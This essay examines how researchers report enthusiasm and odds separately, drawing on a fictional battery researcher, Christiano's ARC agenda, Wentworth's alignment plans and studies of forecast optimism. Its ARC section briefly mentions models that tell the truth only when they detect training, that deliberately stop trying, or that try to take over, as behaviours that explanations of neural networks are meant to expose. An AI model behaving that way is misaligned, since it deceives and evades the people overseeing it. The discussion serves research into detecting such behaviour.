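An independent impression is still a credence, and attachment can inflate it. Ines reached 10% by taking the midpoint between her own 15% and her colleagues' 5%. If her love of the project had raised her impression to 35%, the midpoint would have been 20%. Both numbers would have been too high, even if she had labelled them correctly. Her colleagues would notice the wide gap between her 35% and their 5%, but they would have to ask for her reasons to find out whether it came from attachment or from something she knew about the electrolyte that they didn't. She could also record both numbers for many smaller questions and see whether her impressions are usually too high.

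Reporting two numbers also lets a speaker stress whichever suits her. Suppose a funder supports projects with at least a 12% chance of success. Ines could open with her 15% and mention the 10% in passing. If the battery failed, she could remind everyone that she had said 10%. It would be fairer to say in advance which number she would bet on, and by Aird's rule that is the 10%. However, a funder who is also consulting her colleagues should ask for the 15%, because the 10% already includes their opinions and using it would count them twice.

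The two numbers may not stay separate either. One of Aird's commenters wondered whether they would "bleed into each other". Another thought it hard to keep them apart for long, and suggested that people whose main contribution is sharing opinions should mostly attend to evidence about how things work and partly ignore what others believe. Their own beliefs would then be less useful for decisions, but what they say would be more valuable to everyone else. The problem is easier to handle for a single question, because Ines can write down her 15% before she asks anyone. After a year of lunches with her colleagues, she may no longer be able to say what she would have thought without their influence.

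Neither the inside view nor the overall credence measures conviction. A commenter on the EA Forum, applying the distinction to start-up founders, guessed that some would admit their chance of success must be very small but say that it just feels as if they will succeed, and that they wouldn't be doing it otherwise. That guess sounds familiar. The feeling could be mistaken for an "independent impression" because it seems to come from the founder herself and not from other people.

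Whether a founder's feeling that she will succeed belongs in her inside view depends on what would change it. If she feels this way because 12 of her first 15 customers have renewed, and would feel much less sure if 12 had cancelled, she has an impression and can try to put a number on it. If she would feel the same either way, she has what Soares calls conviction. Reporting that as "90% on my inside view" could lead her listeners to treat a mood as evidence. She would do better to describe the feeling in words and use numbers only for her forecasts, for example by saying, "I feel sure of it, I'd put it at 20% on my own reasoning, and I'd bet at 5%."

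## How do alignment researchers state their enthusiasm and their odds together?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, even if the systems become more capable than the people supervising them. Some alignment researchers, who are real people in Ines's position, publish their plans and their odds together. Paul Christiano did this in 2026, when he returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC). John Wentworth has written about his plan for alignment around the end of every year since 2021.

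### Excited at 10%

In the first paragraph of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) says he is "excited about our chances". Much later, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. Someone who read only the first paragraph would probably guess a higher figure, because "our chances" sounds like a forecast.

He later explains that he is excited because he thinks ARC has the most promising single backup plan in case more conventional alignment methods stop working. He isn't contradicting himself, because even the best available backup plan can be likely to fail. He says ARC's research will be his main focus for the next six months, though he will still spend some time advising governments and AI developers.

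ARC studies neural networks, which are programs with a huge number of values that an automatic process adjusts until the program does well on training examples. Anyone can measure how many random maths problems OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 solves, but Christiano points out that nobody can predict its score by analysing how it works. ARC wants explanations good enough to make such predictions. It would then use them to predict how a model will behave in situations that never came up in training, and to train models that behave well there too. For example, a model might tell the truth only when it detects signs that it is in training. Its training answers would look like an honest model's, but an explanation of why they were accurate could reveal the difference.

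People might not be able to read these explanations. When a commenter asks what one would look like for a chess program, ARC answers that it would estimate the program's chance of winning from a given position, using less computation than playing out many games. If the program had decided not to try in some games, the estimate for those games would be lower. Researchers could similarly estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something terribly wrong, and that estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over.

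Christiano says the plan rests on two big bets. One is that everything a program does has a good explanation. Surprising results in maths and physics nearly always turn out to have one, and he thinks it very likely that neural networks are the same, only much more complicated. The other is that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians both find and explain patterns by hand. An automatic search finds the behaviour of neural networks, so ARC hopes that a similar search can find the explanations. Christiano gives this less than even odds.

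In a footnote, he defines what would count as achieving the most ambitious goals. ARC would have to find explanations for trained networks automatically and efficiently, using methods that work on networks trained on real-world data. The explanations would also have to answer questions about a network that nobody could feasibly answer by running it many times.

He doesn't show how he gets from the two bets to 10%. Suppose he gives the first a 90% chance of paying off, and the second a 40% chance if the first does. The chance that both pay off would then be 36%. To reach 10%, he would have to give everything else that has to go right, including finishing in time, about a 28% chance. Someone who had heard only about the bets could easily overestimate ARC's odds.

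"In time" means before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete. This deadline is sensible, since the work would be of little use afterwards, but it has no fixed date. His 10% therefore depends partly on how quickly other people build more capable AI. If AI progress slowed, ARC's odds should improve even if its researchers learned nothing new.

### How a 10% chance becomes 0.4 percentage points

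Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%. The example shows that he means 2% of the original risk, or 0.4 percentage points, rather than two percentage points, which would be five times as much.

Christiano says that success would cut the risk by a lot, that ARC's current work makes success significantly more likely, and that the work could help in some smaller ways, but he doesn't give most of the numbers behind his estimate. The table shows one way to get 0.4 points from these factors. The 25% is the middle of his 20–30% range for the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI, and the 10% is also his. The other inputs are made up.

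| Step | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Chance that existing methods break down | 25% |
| Fall in takeover risk if ARC's methods succeed in that case | 40 points |
| Average fall in risk from success (25% × 40) | 10 points |
| Chance of success without ARC's work now, and with it | 7% and 10% |
| Fall in risk from the main goals (3% × 10) | 0.3 points |
| Fall in risk from smaller benefits | 0.1 points |
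| Total | 0.4 points |

A very different set of beliefs would give the same total. If success would lower the risk by only 3.75 points on average, but ARC's current work raised its chance from 2% to 10%, the main goals would again contribute 0.3 points. Someone deciding whether to join ARC would want to know which of these is closer to Christiano's view. Success is much more valuable in the table but might well happen without ARC's current work, while in the alternative it depends mostly on that work.

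Christiano defends his excitement about a project that offers only a 0.4-point reduction in risk. He argues that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed and the risk would be much lower. If each project removed 2% of the remaining risk, it would take about 34 projects to halve it. If ten projects each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65%.

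Pursuing several projects with low odds works only if the projects are fairly independent. Christiano's complaint about most current alignment research is that many of the approaches could fail for the same reason. For instance, several rely on finding training settings that make a model behave well in new situations. If sufficiently capable models learn to do whatever training rewards under any settings, all of these approaches will fail. He thinks ARC's methods would probably still work in that case, which makes a 10% chance of success from ARC more useful than another 10% from a project that would fail with the rest.

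### What readers disputed

Some of the disagreement in the comments came from readers who thought Christiano was estimating the probability of a different event. One commenter took his 20–30% to mean that existing methods had a 70–80% chance of keeping AI aligned, and objected that current models aren't aligned. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. His reply cleared up most of the commenter's confusion about the figure, but not their doubts about current methods.

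Christiano also gave what he considers one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle keep working up to broadly superhuman AI, but that people will use them too badly to prevent a takeover. In that case, helping people use the existing methods well may be more useful than preparing a backup.

Another commenter argued that whether a system is aligned depends on people's intentions and circumstances, which aren't inside the network. Following an instruction literally can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another. If this is right, ARC could achieve everything in Christiano's footnote and still not know which behaviour to train for. This objection affects how much success would matter, but not his 10%. If success lowered the risk by half as much as in the table, the total would fall from 0.4 points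 to 0.25. Christiano is confident that success would make a large difference, but he doesn't expect this to be obvious to readers. In reply to a related question, ARC concedes that its account of some of the philosophical difficulties is "far from a complete story".

A third commenter warned that explanations of how AI systems think could also help people build more efficient ones. Christiano presumably meant his estimate to allow for such harms, but he doesn't say how large he thinks they are.

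The bluntest commenter objected that the plan sounded like a bet on P = NP, an unproved claim in computer science that most experts think is false, and added, "I am pretty confident that this will fail". The reply was that the plan might well fail but had little to do with P = NP. The commenter's confidence isn't much of a disagreement, since anyone who gives a project a 10% chance should also be pretty confident that it will fail. We would need a number from the commenter to know whether they disagreed with Christiano.

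Christiano doesn't say whether his 10% is an independent impression or an all-things-considered credence. He says the safety community undervalues this type of work. If other researchers give it worse odds than he does and he hasn't allowed for that, his all-things-considered credence should be lower than 10%. In what appears to be his own comment, Christiano says it is "my own biased view" that ARC's agenda is the most promising way to understand neural networks thoroughly. Admitting this is good, but readers still can't tell how far to adjust the 10%, or whether he has already adjusted it.

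### Finding out within a year

Christiano gives ARC a 10% chance of success, and thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within the next 6–12 months. Suppose ARC would find out within a year in 40% of the cases where it fails, and would never get such bad news in the cases where it succeeds. Out of 100 such projects, 10 would succeed, 36 would discover within a year that they were failing, and 54 would fail later. If a year passed without the bad news, ARC's chance of success should rise to 10 in 64, or about 16%. If Christiano still said 10% then, we could ask him what else had lowered his estimate.

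He doesn't say in the post what the bad news would look like, but the comments give some idea. ARC says it can't yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the ones in AlgZoo, its collection of tiny models, would be a huge milestone. One of these has 432 adjustable values, while Christiano hopes to explain models with trillions. ARC also says it is prepared to give up on a method that doesn't scale as well as the training process itself, but it has no such rule for the whole agenda.

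People could disagree even about whether the AlgZoo milestone has been met. One commenter says they have already worked out exactly how these models behave, using a tool they haven't made public. ARC says it has a fairly precise sense of what it means by "explain", which it will need to judge claims like this and its own progress a year from now.

### From better than even to below 50%

In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2021) proposed to clear up some basic confusions about agents, such as whether a bacterium has goals and what human values are. He would then build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. He had to do both before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, killed everyone. He gave the plan "Better than a 50/50 chance of working in time", and his median guess was that AGI was 10–15 years away.

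A year later, Wentworth explained where his odds came from. His inside view, or gut feeling, had been that the plan would take about eight years, with about three for the core ideas and five to make them work in practice. He called the better-than-even figure an outside view because it allowed for surprises and for people's tendency to underestimate how long things take. Christiano doesn't give his readers this kind of information. But Wentworth doesn't mention counting how often similar research programmes had succeeded, so his outside view seems to have been an inside view with a safety margin. Kahneman's textbook team took more than three times as long as its most pessimistic member had predicted. If Wentworth's estimate were wrong by a factor of three, the plan would take 24 years and finish long after his median date for AGI.

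He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for one part of the theory ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, but at the end of that year he reported that this basically hadn't happened. He was still slightly more optimistic than before, because he had expected progress to fall behind his eight-year estimate, and overall it had roughly kept pace. The theory had advanced considerably faster than he expected, while putting it into practice had gone slightly more slowly. He warned that this pattern can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality, though he wasn't too worried yet.

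His later posts give less information about the odds.

| End of year | Wentworth's odds | What they were about |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Better than 50% | The plan works in time |
| 2022 | Slightly better than before, with no new figure | The plan, with a less definite target |
| 2023 | No overall odds | |
| 2024 | "Definitely below 50%" | A good outcome |
| 2025 | No overall odds | |

The 2021 odds were for the plan succeeding, while the 2024 odds were for a good outcome, which could also happen because somebody else solves the problem or because it turns out to be easier than he thinks. If the plan's success would guarantee a good outcome, then a good outcome must be at least as likely as the plan's success. So by 2024, his odds on the plan must also have been below 50%. We can't tell how far they had fallen, and he said he didn't have a firm number.

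In 2022, Wentworth stopped treating the learning of human values as the main target and decided to find out which targets an AI's own concepts could express. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (Wentworth, 2023) describes a plan to understand an AI's internal concepts well enough to find a good goal among them, and then point the AI at that goal. Wentworth says he isn't really trying to make this particular plan happen. He thinks of it as one of many possible routes and works on problems that would block most of them, mainly understanding which concepts very different minds would all end up using.

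His commitment therefore depends less on the odds of any one plan. Suppose ten routes each have a 4% chance of leading to a solution, only one can work, and eight depend on the same unsolved problem. Those eight routes have a combined 32% chance of success, even though each will almost certainly fail. Ines has a similar reason to study why her ceramic cells crack, even if she gives that design a 2% chance. But if a researcher can always say that the work would help with some other route, it becomes hard to tell when the research has failed. Odds on solving the shared problem by a certain date would be more informative than odds on the plan.

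### Carrying on at worse odds

Much of Wentworth's early optimism came from predicting that alignment would soon become a more mature field. In 2021, he expected that within about five years the field would have a general roadmap and a set of tools, though he was less sure that other people would adopt them. By the end of 2024, he had largely given up hope that the field would mature soon, so he lowered his odds of a good outcome.

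The change didn't make him less committed. He could no longer rely on the field, so he assumed that he and his colleague David Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves. He reported that they had spent three or four months trying to build an image editor from their theory. They now considered the project a major mistake because it hadn't worked well and had taught them very little. They moved on to other work on the same theory.

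Wentworth and Lorell also estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel that they were basically on track. At their existing pace, work that had to be finished in ten years would take 30 to 40. Wentworth thought such an improvement was very plausible, since working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. This seems optimistic to me, because a second improvement of that size would have to come from some other change.

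In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) says that the next foothold in the theory still needs to be found and that it isn't yet clear what it will look like. His original eight-year estimate allowed about three years for the core ideas, so progress has been disappointing by that standard, although he had expected theory and practice to overlap.

A commenter on the 2025 update made a similar criticism, saying that Wentworth and Lorell didn't seem to be making much progress "relative to your stated beliefs of how close you are". The commenter compared their progress with their estimate that they needed to be three to four times as productive. Wentworth and Lorell had already conceded they were behind by giving that estimate, so the criticism works better against the eight-year estimate and the better-than-even odds. The commenter also admitted to not having followed the research in detail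 since the summer of 2024.

A second commenter agreed, and thought Wentworth and Lorell had mistaken a slightly better understanding of some very simple cases for being close to a general theory. Nobody seems to have answered the criticism about progress. The replies mostly discuss whether anyone could redirect an AI's goals in the way the plan requires, and how Wentworth's contributions compare with other people's. Both critics doubt that Wentworth is close to a solution, but they think highly of him as a researcher. The first ranks him third among thinkers about the philosophy of alignment, and the second would very likely put him in the top ten for understanding alignment.

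### The same odds for a bad idea

In his 2023 post, Wentworth discusses what he calls "alignment by default". Developers would reward AI systems for good behaviour in the obvious ways, fix problems as they came up, and hope that the systems had learned roughly human concepts. He had previously given the approach about a 10% chance of working, and he lists it among the field's standard bad ideas.

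Christiano gives about the same odds to ARC's most ambitious goals, and is excited about them. The two figures come from different people and concern different events, but they show how little we can infer about someone's odds from their enthusiasm. The attitudes may differ partly because of how much an extra researcher could add. AI companies have plenty of commercial reasons to reward systems for good behaviour and fix obvious problems, so alignment by default will be tried whether or not Wentworth helps. Few people work on ARC's agenda, so each may make a larger difference.

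Enthusiasm without any odds is even harder to interpret. A commenter on Christiano's post calls ARC's focus on the insides of models the most tractable strategy in the field. The commenter might think it has a 60% chance of success, or a 5% chance when every other strategy has 1%.

### What makes a report informative

Suppose Ines tells her colleagues, "I'm excited about the battery, and I give it a 10% chance." This is honest but not very useful to them. She could add that success means storing twice as much energy as today's batteries at the same price, by the end of her third year. Otherwise, she could later count a battery that stored 30% more energy as a success, or always say that it hadn't worked yet. Wentworth's five-year prediction about his field was useful because he could notice after three years that it was going badly.

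Ines could also break her odds into steps. She might give the electrolyte a 40% chance of surviving a thousand charging cycles, and the battery a 25% chance of meeting its other targets if it does. An electrolyte expert who thinks the first figure should be 20% can work out an overall chance of 5% without having an opinion about manufacturing. Ines has also committed to raising her odds to 25% if the electrolyte survives. If she raises them to 60% instead, her colleagues can ask what else she has learned.

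Her colleagues may also want to know what would happen without her. If there is a 1% chance that someone else would make the battery in the same three years, her work raises the chance of success by 9 percentage points. Since success is worth 100, her work is worth 9, slightly more than the 8 she expects from the safe project. If the chance were 4%, her work on the battery would be worth only 6, even though her own odds of success would still be 10%. She should then choose the safe project, provided nobody else would do it and she cares more about the battery existing than about being the one who makes it. Christiano is unusually helpful here because he estimates both how likely ARC is to succeed and how much its work would change the risk.

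Finally, Ines should say what sign from the research itself would show that the project was failing. In 2021, Wentworth said he would consider a major change of strategy if AGI were only 18–24 months away. That condition covers running out of time, but not the theory turning out to be wrong. Ines can avoid this gap by sharing the stopping rule she wrote down when she committed.

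## Do people keep commitment and forecast apart in practice?

Ines may be honest when she gives the battery a 10% chance and still be wrong, because working on it every day could raise her estimate without her noticing. Kahneman's textbook team was far too hopeful about its book, but it was only one team. Medical researchers offer a much larger sample. They register their plans in a public database before starting a clinical trial, so anyone can later check how the plans turned out.

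### Investigators and their own trials

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered clinical trials, and 740 replied (*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, 2022). Each estimated the chances that the treatment would show a statistically significant benefit, that the trial would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would finish by the registered date. The researchers compared these estimates with the results they could find by mid-2019.

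| Event | Trials with a known result | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment shows a significant benefit | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| The trial recruits enough patients | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% |
| The trial finishes on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three, and their forecasts of the finishing date were very poor. Only 14% of the trials they thought would probably finish on time did so.

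Benjamin and colleagues scored the forecasts by averaging the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The investigators scored 0.25 on benefit, 0.38 on recruitment and 0.52 on timing. Someone who knew nothing about the individual trials could have scored 0.14 on timing by giving each one 27.3%, the on-time rate of other trials registered in the same years. The investigators would also have scored better on timing, about 0.46, if each had given the group's average forecast of 72.2%.

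The investigators had some ability to predict whether their treatments would work. If we pick one trial that showed a benefit and one that didn't, the investigator in the successful trial will have given the higher forecast about 76% of the time. When we compare trials that finished on time with trials that didn't, the figure is 55%, barely better than chance.

Some of the investigators' confidence is hard to justify from the design of a trial. A trial with 80% power will detect a benefit 80% of the time if the treatment works as well as the trial's designers assume. Suppose an investigator is 70% sure the treatment works that well, and thinks that otherwise it doesn't work at all. She should put the chance of a significant benefit at about 57%, which includes a small chance of a false positive. But 23 of the 104 investigators put it at 90% or more.

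Only a few investigators resembled Ines and ran a trial despite having a low opinion of its chances. Sixteen of the 104 gave their treatment a 10% chance or less of showing a benefit, but had registered the trial anyway. This can be reasonable, because doctors also need to know which treatments don't work. It is harder to defend the 16 investigators who gave their trial a 10% chance or less of recruiting enough patients, since a trial that is too small may not answer its question. Benjamin and colleagues doubt that this second group should have started, but also found that investigators who were extremely pessimistic about recruitment or timing forecast better than those with more moderate views.

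### Attachment, selection or show

These forecasts don't show that commitment caused the optimism. The investigators may have become attached to their trials and then overrated them. But optimists may also be more likely to start trials, or the investigators may have reported higher odds than they believed because they felt they should sound confident.

Selection could produce the whole error without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 90 investigators each consider a treatment with a 45% chance of showing a benefit. Thirty of them estimate the chance at 30%, 30 at 45% and 30 at 60%, so their average estimate is correct. If only the 30 most hopeful go ahead, everyone running a trial will overestimate its chances by 15 percentage points, close to the error in the survey.

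Ines would need a different remedy for each explanation. If attachment is the problem, she should write down her forecast before she commits to the battery. If selection is the problem, that wouldn't help, because her forecast would have been too high from the start. She would do better to ask chemists who looked at the idea and turned it down. If people mostly inflate their odds for show, her private estimate may be fine, and her colleagues only need to give her a good reason to reveal it.

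The investigators surveyed may not have reported what they really expected. They weren't rewarded for accuracy, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some may have wanted to project confidence. One in six of those invited replied, and they may not be typical, although their trials mostly resembled a sample of the nonrespondents' trials.

*Accrual to a randomised trial of adjuvant whole brain radiotherapy* compares how many patients hospitals expected to recruit with how many they did recruit, in a study of melanoma that had spread to the brain. Only 4 of 17 hospitals came within 50% of their first estimates. The numbers they put in their contracts were generally lower and closer to what happened. Hospitals that want to join a trial have an obvious reason to estimate high and then promise less, but the paper suggests that these hospitals may have learned how difficult recruitment would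 be as they became more involved. If so, involvement made them more realistic, which is the opposite of the effect attachment would have. Hospitals that checked their medical records also gave more accurate estimates than those that relied on memory.

Alternatively, nearly everybody may be too optimistic about trials, even people with no stake in them. Benjamin and colleagues cite a study of neurology trials in which co-investigators were no more optimistic about the treatments than independent experts. If that were true in general, neither attachment nor selection would be needed to explain the optimism about benefits. Either might still explain the optimism about deadlines, which the study didn't compare.

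*Clinical research nurse predictions of trial failure, recruitment and retention* is a smaller study in which five research nurses, who don't lead the trials, predicted whether trials would finish, stop early or never start. They got 11 of 23 predictions right, identifying 5 of the 7 trials that finished and 6 of the 16 that didn't. Being less invested in the trials didn't make them excellent forecasters, but we can't say whether they were better than the lead investigators, because the nurses made so few predictions and those investigators made none for the same trials.

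### Arguing for a side chosen at random

Organisers of debating competitions decide at random who argues for a motion and who argues against it, so debaters can't choose the side they already believe. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) used this in *Self-Persuasion* to test whether experienced debaters come to believe the side they have to defend.

Researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments. Debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered questions just before the debate. Some questions were about facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, for example, one question was whether more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side would win most of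 the other debates on the same motion. Since this excluded their own debate, they couldn't justify a high estimate by their own skill. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups had the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, each group gave the facts that suited it a probability about 7 percentage points higher than the other group did. Their forecasts of the other debates differed by about 6 points. The judges, who had no side to defend, gave answers between those of the two groups, so each side seems to have moved by about 3.5 points.

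The two online tournaments offer some evidence on whether the debaters were pretending, because the prize for a given question was randomly either 5 or 50 euros. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in forecasts fell from 9.0 points with the small prize to 5.0 with the large one, a drop that Schwardmann and colleagues couldn't distinguish from chance. This suggests that the factual beliefs were mostly sincere, but the forecasts may have been partly pretense.

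Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a gap of about 4 points on the facts, compared with 10 for the others. Experience didn't help with forecasts of other debates, where the gap was about 6 points for both groups. An experienced researcher might similarly learn to read the literature fairly and still be too hopeful about which approach will win.

After debaters heard the other side argue for an hour, the gap in factual beliefs narrowed to about 5 points and the gap in forecasts widened to about 8, but neither change was statistically significant. The next day, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% of its size after the debates. There is some evidence that people are more optimistic while carrying out a decision than while making it, which would favour forecasting before the work starts. The debaters' beliefs suggest that someone who forecasts after a stretch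 of advocacy may need to wait longer than one night.

The judges also predicted the results. They expected a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, when the actual gap was 7.8, and they were almost exactly right about the forecasts. Debate judges are usually experienced debaters, so the bias is known among debaters, yet it persists. In the same way, Ines can know that researchers overrate their own projects and still overrate hers.

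Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the effect to how debaters prepare. They sensibly think of more arguments for their own side, but then don't fully account for having searched harder on that side. Ines spends most of her days thinking of ways to make the electrolyte work, so she finds more of them than ways it could fail. She could partly correct for this by spending an afternoon thinking of reasons the battery will fail. The researchers cite earlier studies in which people argued in a more balanced way after being prompted to consider the opposing side.

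An earlier laboratory experiment makes it harder to tell attachment from show. In *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), two of the debate study's researchers asked people to bet on their own results in an intelligence test. People who knew they could earn money by persuading others of their ability became about 6 percentage points more confident, even in their bets. So a founder who begins by exaggerating her odds for investors may come to believe the exaggeration.

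The debaters' shift is small compared with the investigators' errors, and about a fifth as large as the average effect in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. But the debaters had spent 15 minutes on a side they hadn't chosen, while most researchers choose their projects and then work on them for years. Those differences could make the effect much larger in researchers, though the years also give them more time to learn from bad results.

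### Fans who want their team to win

"Desirability bias" is the tendency to think an outcome is more likely because one wants it. Football fans are a better test of this bias than debaters, because fans can want an outcome without having to argue for it. Debaters have to produce arguments, so their beliefs may shift because of the arguing and not because they want to win.

Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, asked American football fans to predict games every week of a 17-week season. Fans could earn up to $3.50 a week for accuracy, and the best forecaster each week won $50. The 386 fans who completed at least 14 weeks predicted a win for their favourite team 69% of the time, although those teams won only half their games.

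After four months of results, the bias was as strong as it had been after four weeks. The fans got better at telling which games their own team would win, but they still expected too many wins overall. Massey and colleagues illustrate the difference with two weather forecasters in a city with an average temperature of 50°F. One predicts 50°F every day, which is right on average but useless for choosing a coat. The other can tell warm days from cold ones but is 10 degrees too high on average.

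Like the second forecaster, the clinical investigators could partly tell good treatments from bad ones when they predicted benefits, but they expected too many to work. If Ines forecasts the same way, her colleagues should still listen when she says that one electrolyte is more promising than another, but lower both of her estimates somewhat.

Selection could still explain some of the bias, because people may choose to support teams they already overrate. Massey and colleagues allowed for each team's record, the betting odds and how much each fan knew about the team, and most of the bias remained. Each week they also asked half the fans how badly they wanted their team to win, and those who wanted it more were more likely to predict a win. This is suggestive, but fans were asked after making their predictions, so some may have wanted a win more because they had just predicted one.

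Earlier experiments that tried to create a desire in the laboratory mostly found weak effects or none, and one review called the evidence for desirability bias "surprisingly thin". Massey and colleagues reply that a $5 prize may not make people want an outcome as much as fans want their team to win. That is plausible, and a researcher's wish for her project to succeed is surely more like a fan's. But if they're right, the best evidence comes from people whose desires experimenters couldn't assign.

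A fan might also pick her own team out of loyalty, without believing that it will win. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, offered 770 fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting one game. Of those predicting their favourite team's game, 81.0% chose that team for $5 and 75.7% chose it for $50. Bookmakers favoured these fans' teams in about 54.5% of cases, so a well-informed neutral observer would have picked them about that often. By that rough standard, raising the prize tenfold removed only about a fifth of the excess over 54.5%, and that drop could have been due to chance.

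Simmons and Massey then looked only at the 313 people who seemed entirely sincere. These people had given their predicted winner more than a 50% chance, would have been more surprised by a loss than by a win, said they were extremely motivated to be accurate, and said they genuinely believed the prediction. They still favoured their own teams. A fan could have predicted a win out of loyalty and given all four answers insincerely, but only an unusually loyal fan would give up a good chance at $50 to do so.

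The fans also had no influence on the result, so their forecasts couldn't double as targets, the way a researcher's forecast about her own work can. An investigator who writes "finished by June" may be telling her staff what to aim for, as Salamon sets herself a target when she gives herself three hours for an email. That could explain why the investigators were so much worse at predicting dates than benefits, since they could hurry their staff but had no such control over whether the drug worked.

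### People who fund other people's projects

If attachment is a large part of the problem, people should make better forecasts about projects they support but don't run. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, write down predictions when they investigate a grant, for example that a grantee has a 70% chance of reaching a certain milestone within a year (Prieto, 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*).

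By March 2022, the staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. They were well calibrated overall but less good at resolution, which means giving high odds to things that happen and low odds to things that don't. If someone gives each of 100 milestones a 60% chance and grantees reach 60 of them, the forecasts have perfect calibration but no resolution.

The grantmakers' odds were about right overall but didn't separate successes from failures very well. When the investigators predicted benefits, they could partly separate the two but were too hopeful. We would expect this if the people running a project know more about it and are also more attached to it. But the two groups answered different questions, and the grantmakers had more practice, so the comparison is only suggestive.

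The grantmakers' record may also look better than it should. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could score it generously if the milestone was vague. Another 602 predictions were ready to score but hadn't been scored yet, and staff planned to score many of them when the grants came up for renewal. If a grant went so badly that nobody considered renewing it, its predictions may have stayed unscored.

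GiveWell, which finds and funds cost-effective charities, also checked its staff's predictions about grants and found them slightly too optimistic. Some predictions about what an updated analysis would show by a certain date reached that date before staff had done the analysis, often because the grantee's activities had taken longer than expected. Even careful forecasters under no obvious pressure to be hopeful can misjudge how long things take.

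### Founders who believe one thing and act on another

Both the investigators and the fans reported beliefs that leaned towards what they wanted. A recent working paper examines the relationship from the other direction, testing whether what changes founders' beliefs also changes their commitment.

*Verdicts, Not Evidence* (Claude 5 Fable, 2026) uses a 2015 survey of 9,322 people who had tried to raise money on Kickstarter. The paper warrants more caution than usual because its author is an AI model made by Anthropic. Ethan Mollick, the business school researcher who collected the survey, reports in *what it feels like to work with mythos* that the model produced the paper from a single prompt and one piece of feedback. The draft is dated 4 June 2026 and shows no sign of peer review. A reader of Mollick's post asked another AI model to review the paper, and that review recommended major revisions,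 partly because the paper's strongest claims had not been registered in advance.

The survey measured confidence by asking founders whether they agreed that they would succeed in raising funds if they launched another campaign of similar size. The paper measures commitment by whether founders had worked on the project full time, formed an organisation for it or hired anyone. Confidence jumped when a campaign reached its target, rose until the campaign had raised about 125% of the target, and then levelled off. Commitment depended on how many dollars the campaign raised, rather than on how that amount compared with the target.

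Suppose two founders both raise 110% of their targets, but one collects $5,500 and the other $55,000. By the paper's estimates, the second founder will be much more committed, by about 0.6 standard deviations, but slightly less confident.

The survey shows that commitment and forecast can diverge, but not that firmly committed founders forecast accurately. It asked about confidence only once, after the campaign, and nobody checked whether the founders would have succeeded again. The wording also explains much of the pattern. Founders judged whether they could raise a similar amount again, so one who had raised $55,000 had no reason to be more confident than one who had raised $5,500. The founder who raised more may also have hired someone because she could afford to, not because she was more devoted to her project.

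The split was also an exploratory finding. The paper's registered prediction was that founders who launched a campaign partly to test demand would respond more strongly to the result than other founders, but they didn't. The comparison between dollars and targets was added later, after a reader objected that the failed predictions were of limited interest on their own. The split mostly held up in a random half of the data and in a set of smaller projects excluded from the earlier analysis, so it probably isn't a fluke of this sample. A new survey would be a much better test.

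The failed prediction may be the more useful result for Ines. About 39% of the founders said they had launched partly to find out whether people wanted the product. They seem to have interpreted the outcome the same way as the other founders, although those whose campaigns failed were somewhat more likely to conclude that they had been wrong about demand. If this is right, calling a project an experiment doesn't make a person more responsive to how it turns out, so Ines would still need her stopping rule.

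The founders' memories may also have changed. The more a campaign raised relative to its target, the more likely its founder was to say she had launched it to test demand, and the less likely she was to say she couldn't have found the money elsewhere. Claude 5 Fable attributes this to founders rewriting their motives after a success. Founders who really meant to test demand may instead have offered more popular products. Either way, a researcher who wants to know what a founder originally expected should look at what she wrote at the time.

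### How much to take off a stated 10%

Unlike all these groups, alignment researchers give their own projects low odds. Christiano gives ARC's most ambitious goals a 10% chance, while the trial investigators gave themselves a 72% chance of finishing on time. But a low estimate can still be too high. If the true chance is 2%, someone who says 10% has overestimated it fivefold, even if she sounds modest.

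We can see how serious this is by applying the errors in these studies to Ines's stated 10%. This is easiest with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The investigators' average forecast of a significant benefit was 59.6%, or odds of about 1.48, but the observed odds were about 0.76, so their odds were about 1.9 times too high. If Ines's odds are too high by the same factor, her 10% should be about 5.4%.

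| If the forecast is as inflated as | A stated 10% should be about |
|---|---|
| Debaters' beliefs about facts that suit their side | 8.8% |
| Investigators' forecasts of a significant benefit | 5.4% |
| Investigators' forecasts of recruitment | 2.2% |
| Investigators' forecasts of finishing on time | 0.7% |

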